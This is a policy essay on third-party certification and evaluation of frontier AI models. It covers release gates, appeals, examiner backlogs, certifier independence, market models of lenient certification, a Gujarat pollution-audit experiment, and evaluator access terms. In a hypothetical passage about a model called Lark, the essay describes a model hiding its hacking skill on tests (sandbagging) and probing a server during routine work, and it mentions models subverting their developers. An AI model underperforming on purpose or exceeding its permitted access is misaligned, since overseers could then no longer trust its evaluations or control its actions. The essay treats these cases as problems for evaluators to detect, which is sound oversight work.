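In June, OpenAI and Anthropic offered Congress rival plans. Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under that plan, the most capable models would have to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model. Khan concludes that this "is not really a gate". Anthropic's plan, which followed eight days later and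 is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a system that failed its tests.

In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 provides for independent certification before release only in limited cases. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider carries out this assessment itself. For some biometric systems, an outside organisation, called a notified body, must do it, and the provider may not put the system on the market without that body's certificate. General-purpose models, including frontier models, need no approval before release. Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model, for example to investigate a systemic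 risk. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine.

| Scheme | Who grants the authority | Who or what it covers | Must the developer submit? | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | A state agency, which designates and registers auditors | Auditors of AI systems and models | No | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
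| Illinois's SB 315 (law) | The state legislature | Frontier developers | Yes, every year | Publication |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The companies that signed | Their own safety controls | Only because they promised to | Internal teams respond, under a board committee |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Department, which licenses verifiers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes, with a report at least every six months | A written response; suspension if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
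| OpenAI's plan (proposal) | Congress, through CAISI | The most capable models | Yes, before release | Publication; the developer may release anyway |
| EU notified bodies (law, not yet applied) | National authorities, which designate them | Some biometric systems | Yes, before sale | No sale in the EU |
| EU evaluation of general-purpose models (law) | The AI Act, which empowers the Commission | General-purpose models | If the Commission decides to evaluate | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall; fines |

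### Who hears an appeal

A right to appeal matters most when the certifier can stop a release. A developer can ignore an advisory opinion it disagrees with, so California's laws give developers no route of appeal. The EU's AI Act requires a procedure for appealing the decisions of notified bodies, because their refusal keeps a product off the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop a model. If a verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate and catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent.

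The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the developer may see everything the Secretary relied on. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing, so the first appeal goes to the person who made the decision. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and until the Secretary replaces it with a final order, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

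A frontier model could therefore be off the market for six weeks before any judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. That would be a serious setback for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. The company would still be in a better position than Anthropic was in June 2026, when the government gave no specific reasons for its order, because the bill would require a written order that describes the danger and sets the conditions for lifting it. The federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An administration could try to avoid the procedure by giving some other reason, and the courts would then have to decide what the real reason was.

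The bill has no comparable procedure for a developer that thinks its verifier is wrong. The Under Secretary may order a further assessment to reproduce the findings, but the developer has no right to one. The developer also has less need of one, because an adverse report does not by itself stop sales. In a wide range of cases between a minor weakness and an imminent catastrophe, the verifier could report that the safeguards were inadequate and the developer could keep selling.

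### If the examiner runs out of time

Any law that requires an examination before release needs a rule for late examinations. OpenAI's plan would set a legal time limit, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when the agency was most overloaded.

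Suppose developers submit six models at the start of every month. The examiner has four teams, which take the models in order of arrival, and each team needs a month to examine one model. The legal limit is two months.

| Month | Waiting from earlier | Newly submitted | Examined | Released unexamined at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
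| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

For three months the scheme appears to work, although the queue is growing. From the fourth month on, a third of the models are released without a verdict, even though every team is fully occupied and nobody has cheated. Six models are submitted each month, and the four teams can examine only four. A three-month limit would delay the first unexamined release until the end of the seventh month, but after that the share would again be one third.

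The opposite rule, that no model may be released without a verdict, shifts the burden to the developers. The queue grows by two models a month, so after a year 24 models are waiting, which is six months' work for the teams. Some of these models are probably harmless products that people would have found useful.

Khan proposes either giving the agency enough money to keep up or replacing automatic permission with something like a limited extension. The extension helps if the overload is temporary, but not if the agency is permanently too small. In the example, if submissions fall to three a month from the fifth month on, a three-month limit lets the teams examine everything, while a two-month limit still lets two models through. Money may not be enough either. Khan reads an earlier draft bill as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks experts would be the scarcest resource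 at that level of funding because AI companies can pay them more.

Automatic permission also rewards bad behaviour. A developer that expected an unfavourable verdict could submit its model when the queue was longest, or answer the examiner's questions slowly. A law could pause the deadline while the examiner waits for answers. It could also let the examiner start with the models that seemed most dangerous, so that the two left over each month would be those that seemed least dangerous. But the examiner would have to rank the models before testing them, and one purpose of an examination is to find unexpected abilities.

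A model released because the time for examination ran out has no certificate. The law should require the developer to say so plainly, because customers who know that examination is compulsory may assume that every model on the market has passed.

### Public and private certifiers

OpenAI's plan and the FRONTIER Act both rely, at least partly, on private assessors. Khan questions this because there are only about five frontier developers, whereas the US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to handle. A government examiner could start sooner, she argues, and would not depend on fees from the company it was judging. The government also has classified intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. A private firm testing whether a model could help build a weapon may not be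 allowed to know the correct answers.

Some of these advantages are still theoretical. Khan notes that the security clearances and arrangements for sharing data between agencies do not exist in usable form. A government examiner would also have to recruit from the companies it examined, because few people elsewhere have the skills, and some recruits would expect to go back. If each version and each major internal use needed a verdict, five developers could keep a large agency busy. Khan therefore allows that a mixture of public and private examiners may be reasonable.

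Private certifiers can bring a wider range of skills. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology and his colleagues, whose guidelines Jefferson Public Radio describes, think a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. No single agency is likely to have all of them. Several private groups examining the same model may also catch each other's mistakes. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to admit several groups. But Khan thinks there is not yet a meaningful pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI. A company that chooses and pays its own certifier also has a reason to look for a lenient one.

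An overseer is meant to solve this problem. California will accept public reports of misconduct by registered auditors, investigate alleged violations, and remove offenders from the registry. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong incentive to report every flaw they notice. Some reports would probably become long and defensive, but that seems a smaller danger than leniency. The threat of losing a licence would also have to be the main form of discipline, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

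Oversight is easiest where the offence leaves a record, such as a hidden financial interest or a false statement in an application. It is much harder to tell whether a verifier missed a dangerous ability. The overseer would have to repeat the test, which requires the kind of experts whose scarcity was the reason for using private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 make this harder by letting applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two licensed verifiers could disagree about the same model because they measured different things. The FRONTIER Act at least instructs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments.

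The government needs its own technical expertise even if it licenses private certifiers. There are so few frontier developers that it makes sense for officials to test directly whether a system can help with weapons or serious hacking, since they know things about these risks that private firms do not. Private certifiers could test for other risks, provided the overseer has enough staff to repeat a sample of their work without warning.

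### The case against a release gate

People who want more outside testing can still oppose making release depend on the results. In a 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, roughly three out of four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models. OpenAI's plan would meet that demand without letting anyone block a release.

One objection is that the tests are not good enough to decide whether a system can be released. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. An error in an advisory opinion may do little harm, because the developer can publish a rebuttal and go ahead with the release. If release requires certification, the same error keeps a useful product off the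 market or gives a dangerous one official approval. O'Shaughnessy adds that organisations facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum needed to comply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, however, argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that exist only for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law requires a result or only a procedure.

The best reply is that a law could make release depend only on safeguards a certifier can test, such as Lark's. For now, Cotra's objection about measurement rules out a similar requirement for loss of control, so the law would leave out some of the worst dangers.

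Delay is the objection that has most influenced the White House. In May, Trump postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it might weaken America's technological lead. In the order he signed in June, he asked for about a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month's delay hurts a developer in close competition and also holds back safety improvements. But all developers would face the same wait, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival, and the examiner could do much of the work during training. This reply depends on the examiner keeping up, and it is weaker if foreign developers can release without waiting.

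Requiring certification before release may entrench large firms, because they can afford an examination more easily than a newcomer can. Khan describes the evaluation and audit requirements in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its financial thresholds, but then the law covers fewer developers. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but had no revenue would not have to retain a verifier, however dangerous its model, though the Secretary's emergency powers would still apply to it. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law could not easily adapt if dangerous models became cheap to build. Thresholds based on tested abilities would match the danger more closely, but every newcomer would need at least a brief test, which a public fund could pay for.

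The objection about political control is harder to answer. A government that must approve releases can favour a friendly company or punish a critic simply by delaying a decision. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish the still-confidential framework his administration uses to review frontier models. But political interference can also happen without an approval requirement. Anthropic lost the use of two models in June although no American law required approval before release.

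Published criteria, written reasons and an early appeal to someone outside the government would all make an official's power to refuse permission harder to misuse. The FRONTIER Act provides for written reasons but leaves the early hearing with the Secretary. A deadline also helps. Automatic permission after two months protects the public poorly when the examiner is short of staff, but it prevents an official from blocking a model by never deciding. A court with the power to order a prompt decision could prevent the same delay without releasing the model by default.

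If Congress does not require certification before release, states might try to do so themselves. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, including certification as a condition of release. Companies would have one set of rules instead of fifty. Khan warned about OpenAI's plan that Congress could displace state laws before the federal replacement worked, and the FRONTIER Act carries the same risk. The bill sets no delay for its limits on the states, but the duty to retain a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing.

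## Independence from the party being judged

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its verifier from among government-licensed firms. The licence would mean officials thought the firm competent, but a competent firm may still be afraid to give a large client bad news. A certifier's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who can end its work, and what its staff expect from the developer later.

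Certifiers often have some of these kinds of independence but not others. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. But companies give METR access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and METR has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship". A company that disliked METR's findings could not cut METR's salaries, but it could refuse to give METR access again. The UK's AISI has a government budget and no developer can dismiss its staff, yet it could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

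A developer can also shorten an examination without dismissing the evaluator. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

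An evaluator may also depend on the developer for other business. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Even if Anthropic paid a fixed fee for the evaluation, Accenture would have to consider how a harsh report might affect that other business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

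Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls an evaluation "third-party" only if the evaluator has no contract with the developer, and calls contracted work "second-party". By that definition, much of what companies and legislators call third-party auditing is second-party. For example, Illinois's audit law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission their own audits from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Researchers without a contract are freer to criticise, but they usually have much less access.

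### How a client gets a lenient verdict

Suppose Lark 2's developer can choose between two certifiers that apply the same standard. One would have ten specialists attack the safeguards for 200 hours, and the other would have five specialists do so for 40. The developer picks the shorter examination, which is cheaper and less likely to find a fault. After losing the contract, the stricter firm offers 60 hours the following year. The examinations have become weaker even though both firms have reported honestly.

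The developer gains more if it can see a draft verdict and go elsewhere when the verdict is bad. Suppose that every certifier is honest but mistakenly passes an unsafe product one time in five. With one certifier, an unsafe product has a 20 percent chance of a certificate. If the developer can try a second certifier after a refusal, the chance rises to 36 percent, and with a third it is about 49 percent. Customers see the one certificate and never hear about the refusals. (The calculation assumes that the certifiers make unrelated mistakes. If they all overlook the same faults, shopping around helps the developer less.)

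Repeat business adds to the pressure. A certifier that refuses Lark 2 may also lose the work on Lark 3 and Lark 4, and with only about five frontier developers, it cannot easily find another client. Consulting contracts make a client even more valuable. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

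A certifier that wants to keep a client without lying can write a vague report. It can call Lark's safeguards "appropriate for the intended use" and leave out that the best attack drew usable answers to 5 of the 100 harmful requests, the most allowed for a pass. A developer that barely passed then holds the same certificate as one that passed easily. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on pass/fail labels, notes that product certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact test results confidential. It also compares the voluntary American label Energy Star, which shows only that a product meets a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the product's exact energy use.

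### Two models of paid certifiers

A certifier may prefer vague reports even if no client is pressing for them. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a market in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not. A certifier, which can find out the quality, sets a fee and commits in advance to a rule about what it will disclose. Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard.

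A hypothetical market shows why. Buyers value products at $0 to $100, and every value is equally common. If the certifier publishes exact values, only sellers of the better products will pay. Its best fee is $25, which the top half of sellers will pay, so it earns $12.50 per product on average. (The seller of a $50 product gets $25 either way. With a certificate she gets $50 less the fee, and without one she gets the average value of the uncertified products.) If the certifier instead publishes only that a product is certified, buyers will pay $50, the average value, for any certified product. They assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller will pay a fee of almost $50, and the certifier earns nearly four times as much while telling buyers almost nothing.

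In that model, sellers cannot change the quality of their products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose the quality. The seller then offers better products than it would without a certifier, but not as good as if buyers could see the quality for themselves.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, assuming they keep to their announced rules. Under that assumption, this seems to be a good argument for a large market of private AI certifiers. Credit rating agencies, which estimate the risk that a borrower will default, have no such commitment, and *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition among them.

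In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. A rating agency receives a signal about the investment that is right more often than wrong. It proposes a rating to the firm selling the investment (the issuer), which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency loses some of its reputation and therefore future income.

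An agency that has seen a bad signal therefore weighs the fee against the risk of exposure. Suppose that signals are right 80 percent of the time and that half of bad investments default. An investment with a bad signal then has a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, chance of default. If a default after a good rating would cost the agency $10 million in future business, the expected cost of lying is $4 million, so lying is profitable for a $5 million fee but not for a $3 million one. In a boom, when perhaps only a tenth of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $800,000, and lying becomes profitable for the $3 million fee too.

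Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies inflate ratings more in good times, when failures are rare and more investors are trusting, and that they favour issuers who bring large or repeated business. They find that under a broad range of conditions two agencies serve the market worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but the issuer can choose to buy only the more favourable one. When they extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on its earlier conduct, one agency is better than two in every case. They cite research showing that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor.

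The two models disagree about competition because they make different assumptions about honesty and about what sellers can hide. AI certification resembles the market for credit ratings if developers can hide a certifier's refusal and customers check only for a certification mark. The credit model also suggests that AI certifiers would be most lenient where mistakes take longest to discover. If Lark's safeguards are weak, somebody may publish a jailbreak within hours of release, which would embarrass the certifier. But if a certifier wrongly states that a model has no tendency to subvert its developer, the mistake may not be discovered for years, so the certifier risks less by being generous.

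Bolton and colleagues also examine an agreement between the three main rating agencies and New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but not the issuer's reason to shop around, so the agencies must also publish every rating an issuer requests. Even then, a fee that does not depend on the result gives an agency little reason to invest in accuracy, and someone may have to supervise its methods.

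### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists tested a more thorough reform with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in air and water. The auditors reported to both the plant and the regulator.

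The rules already contained safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification for false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so auditors presumably skipped some of them.

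The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
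| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew about | Unannounced checks of a random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on agreement with the checks |

Staff from independent engineering colleges made the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also checked some plants that were still audited under the existing system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

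Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

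The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. But false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit and the checks found only 14 percent there.

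The researchers also measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits. Average emissions under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest reductions. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

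Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, a well-paid auditor can still take a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, and without an adequate fee, an auditor cannot afford to take the measurements. The experiment also casts doubt on some popular safeguards. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, yet more than a quarter of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

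### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy because it needs only a fund and a fixed scale of fees. Random assignment would be harder with few certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations could examine a frontier model, a developer could build ties with all of them, and a random draw might send hacking specialists to judge a biological risk. A regulator could instead choose the certifier by expertise, and the developer still could not dismiss a strict certifier or bargain over the fee.

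Repeat checks would work well for a fixed test. A second team could put Lark's 100 harmful requests to the same version, using the certifier's recorded technique, and compare the number of usable answers. Repeat checks would work less well for a search for new jailbreaks, which depends on skill and luck. Gujarat paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the checks. If a certifier found a jailbreak that the second team missed, that formula would penalise the better work. It would be fairer to penalise a certifier only if the second team found a serious fault in a system that the certifier had passed.

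An overseer could also test a certifier by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In AI, the overseer could give the certifier a version of a system with a deliberately weakened safeguard. If the certifier passed it, the overseer would know that the certifier had been careless or too lenient, without having to know the true risk of a real product. The method works only for faults that somebody knows how to create, so it could not test whether the certifier would notice a new kind of danger.

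Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator punished violations. AI developers can usually ignore an unwelcome finding, so even honest reports may give them little reason to improve their safeguards. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs at most about $600,000, so even the smallest contribution would pay for 16 audits.

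In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that "the problem, as always, is money". The fund's weak point is that companies would contribute voluntarily. A company angered by a verdict could withhold its next payment, and all the contributors might prefer lenient verdicts for everyone. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the first money. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would need a law.

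The developer should not choose the certifier, no matter who pays. At present it usually does. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors when, and in as much depth as, the developers think most useful. If a regulator or fund chose instead, the developer would need a way to challenge an appointment on stated grounds, such as the certifier's ties to a rival. Where the developer still chooses, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent it from shopping for a favourable auditor. For example, if every certifier had to attack Lark's safeguards for 200 hours, the developer could not get an easier examination by hiring a firm that offered 40.

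Disclosure of interests is easier and has already begun. AEF-1 includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of the evaluation, and outsiders know about the four days because SecureBio disclosed them under it. But disclosure doesn't change the incentives. In Bolton and colleagues' model, only sophisticated investors allow for the agency's interests, so a warning would help only if trusting investors acted on it. Disclosure is more useful for enforcing other rules, such as a ban on owning the developer's shares.

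Share ownership is a practical problem because many qualified assessors come from AI companies and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, often cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. An assessor with $500,000 of a developer's shares would lose $50,000 if her refusal to certify a system lowered the share price by 10 percent. Shares in a rival could tempt her to refuse too readily. Banning all shareholders would exclude some of the best candidates, but a certifier could keep them off cases that affect the value of their shares.

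Assessors may also hope for a job at the company they are judging. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing. Such a rule makes a future job offer less tempting, but it also makes auditing a less attractive career when experts are scarce. A narrower rule, barring assessors for a year or two from joining companies whose systems they have judged, would deal with the most direct conflict and discourage fewer experts from auditing.

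A central demand of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is that companies have several certifiers at once. The letter, which more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September, came six days after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. It asks companies to choose organisations with different expertise and to let them share where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

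The letter also sets conditions for independence. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture's other work with Anthropic would break the rule on outside business if it counts as significant. The payment condition still allows a developer to choose an evaluator, pay a flat fee and hire a more agreeable one next time. Many signatories are evaluators who would gain work if companies followed the letter's advice, though the restrictions would apply to them too.

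Having several certifiers protects the public only if the developer cannot choose among their verdicts. Under the arrangement Bolton and colleagues criticise, a client can seek a second opinion in the hope of a more favourable verdict. If every certifier has to publish, a second opinion makes the client more likely to be caught. The certifiers also have to examine the same question. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which will have its own focus, according to thezvi. This covers more areas, but if Apollo misses something in its area, the other three may not be looking there.

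None of these remedies helps if the certifier is given the wrong task. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Evaluators who come to like their hosts

An evaluator with no financial interest may still go easy on people she works beside every day. Krywko quotes two critics of Amodei's proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday staff drinks and almost become friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

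But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. OpenAI argues that long-term relationships with evaluators help everyone keep up with emerging risks. The company has an interest in using evaluators it knows, but a team that has followed several models will probably notice changes that a newcomer would miss.

Placing an evaluator inside the company also does not guarantee that staff will talk freely. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator working among staff who are afraid to speak may take more care to stay on good terms with management.

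Defenders of embedding evaluators can cite bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, government examiners work on site at the largest banks for much of the year. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and for a year after senior examiners leave, the law bars them from working for a bank they supervised. Embedded AI evaluators mostly lack these protections. Even with them, critics accused bank supervisors of deferring to the banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The example shows that on-site examination is practical, but it is weak evidence that examiners stay impartial.

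Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment offers some indirect evidence on this. The same auditors became more truthful when the incentives changed, so a habit of pleasing clients can be broken. But they spent only about three days a year at each plant, which is hardly enough time to form friendships. An AI certifier could reduce the risk from friendship by moving individual staff to another company every year or so, while the organisation stays, and by having colleagues who have never worked at the developer write the verdict.

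## Access to evidence and the right to publish

An independent certifier can still misjudge a system if it sees too little of it. It can also reach the right conclusion but be unable to prove it if the developer may remove evidence from the report. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but their terms differ a good deal in what evaluators can see and publish.

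### Six kinds of access

Suppose Lark 2's developer claims that the model lacks the skill to break into a company's network. A certifier could test the claim with six kinds of access, from the shallowest to the deepest:

- The public product shows what a customer gets. Lark refuses to help, so the certifier cannot tell whether it is unable or only unwilling.
- With the safeguards off, the certifier can see what Lark does when nothing blocks the answer. Lark attempts a set of hacking exercises and fails most of them.
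- With the weights and internals, the certifier can ask whether Lark is really trying. It can read the model's unedited reasoning, study the activity inside the network, or train the model briefly on similar exercises. If the score leaps after very little training, the skill was probably there already.
- Training records help to explain why Lark holds back. Perhaps the developer rewarded low scores on dangerous tasks, or an earlier checkpoint solved the exercises easily.
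- Incident reports and monitoring logs can reveal whether Lark has used the skill outside a test, for example by probing a server while it was doing routine work for the developer's staff.
- In private interviews, staff can mention what the records leave out, such as a log that nobody handed over or a warning that a manager ignored.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says talking to employees is valuable because "they tell you what you're missing."

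Developers had granted some of this access before 2026. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review a pilot risk report by Anthropic. A certifier need not go through the six in order. METR's present team at Anthropic, for example, can question staff freely but cannot see the models' architecture (how their parts fit together).

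Evaluators need time to use deep access. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that there was so much material that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. At ten minutes per transcript, one person can read about 1,400 in six working weeks. If the developer hands over 100,000, a team of three can read about 4 percent of them in that time.

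### The September pledges and the October negotiations

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in return, and a few days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase makes clear what happens when a finding rests on a trade secret.

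OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of them is to allow time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for a working jailbreak, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. But the developer might release the model during the waiting period, and customers would then be using it before they could read the warning. A certifier would need either a fixed limit on the wait or a rule that the developer can't release the model until the wait is over.

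The companies were less generous in contract negotiations than in their pledges. Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

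Both companies disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. By then the evaluators had some bargaining power, because both chief executives had made their promises in public.

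On 14 October METR proposed terms that any developer could adopt: private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### What the contracts provide

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. The third adds access like an employee's, and so far only METR has it. OpenAI does not use common tiers and negotiated separate terms with each of the four organisations it signed in November. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with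 OpenAI* and thezvi for OpenAI.

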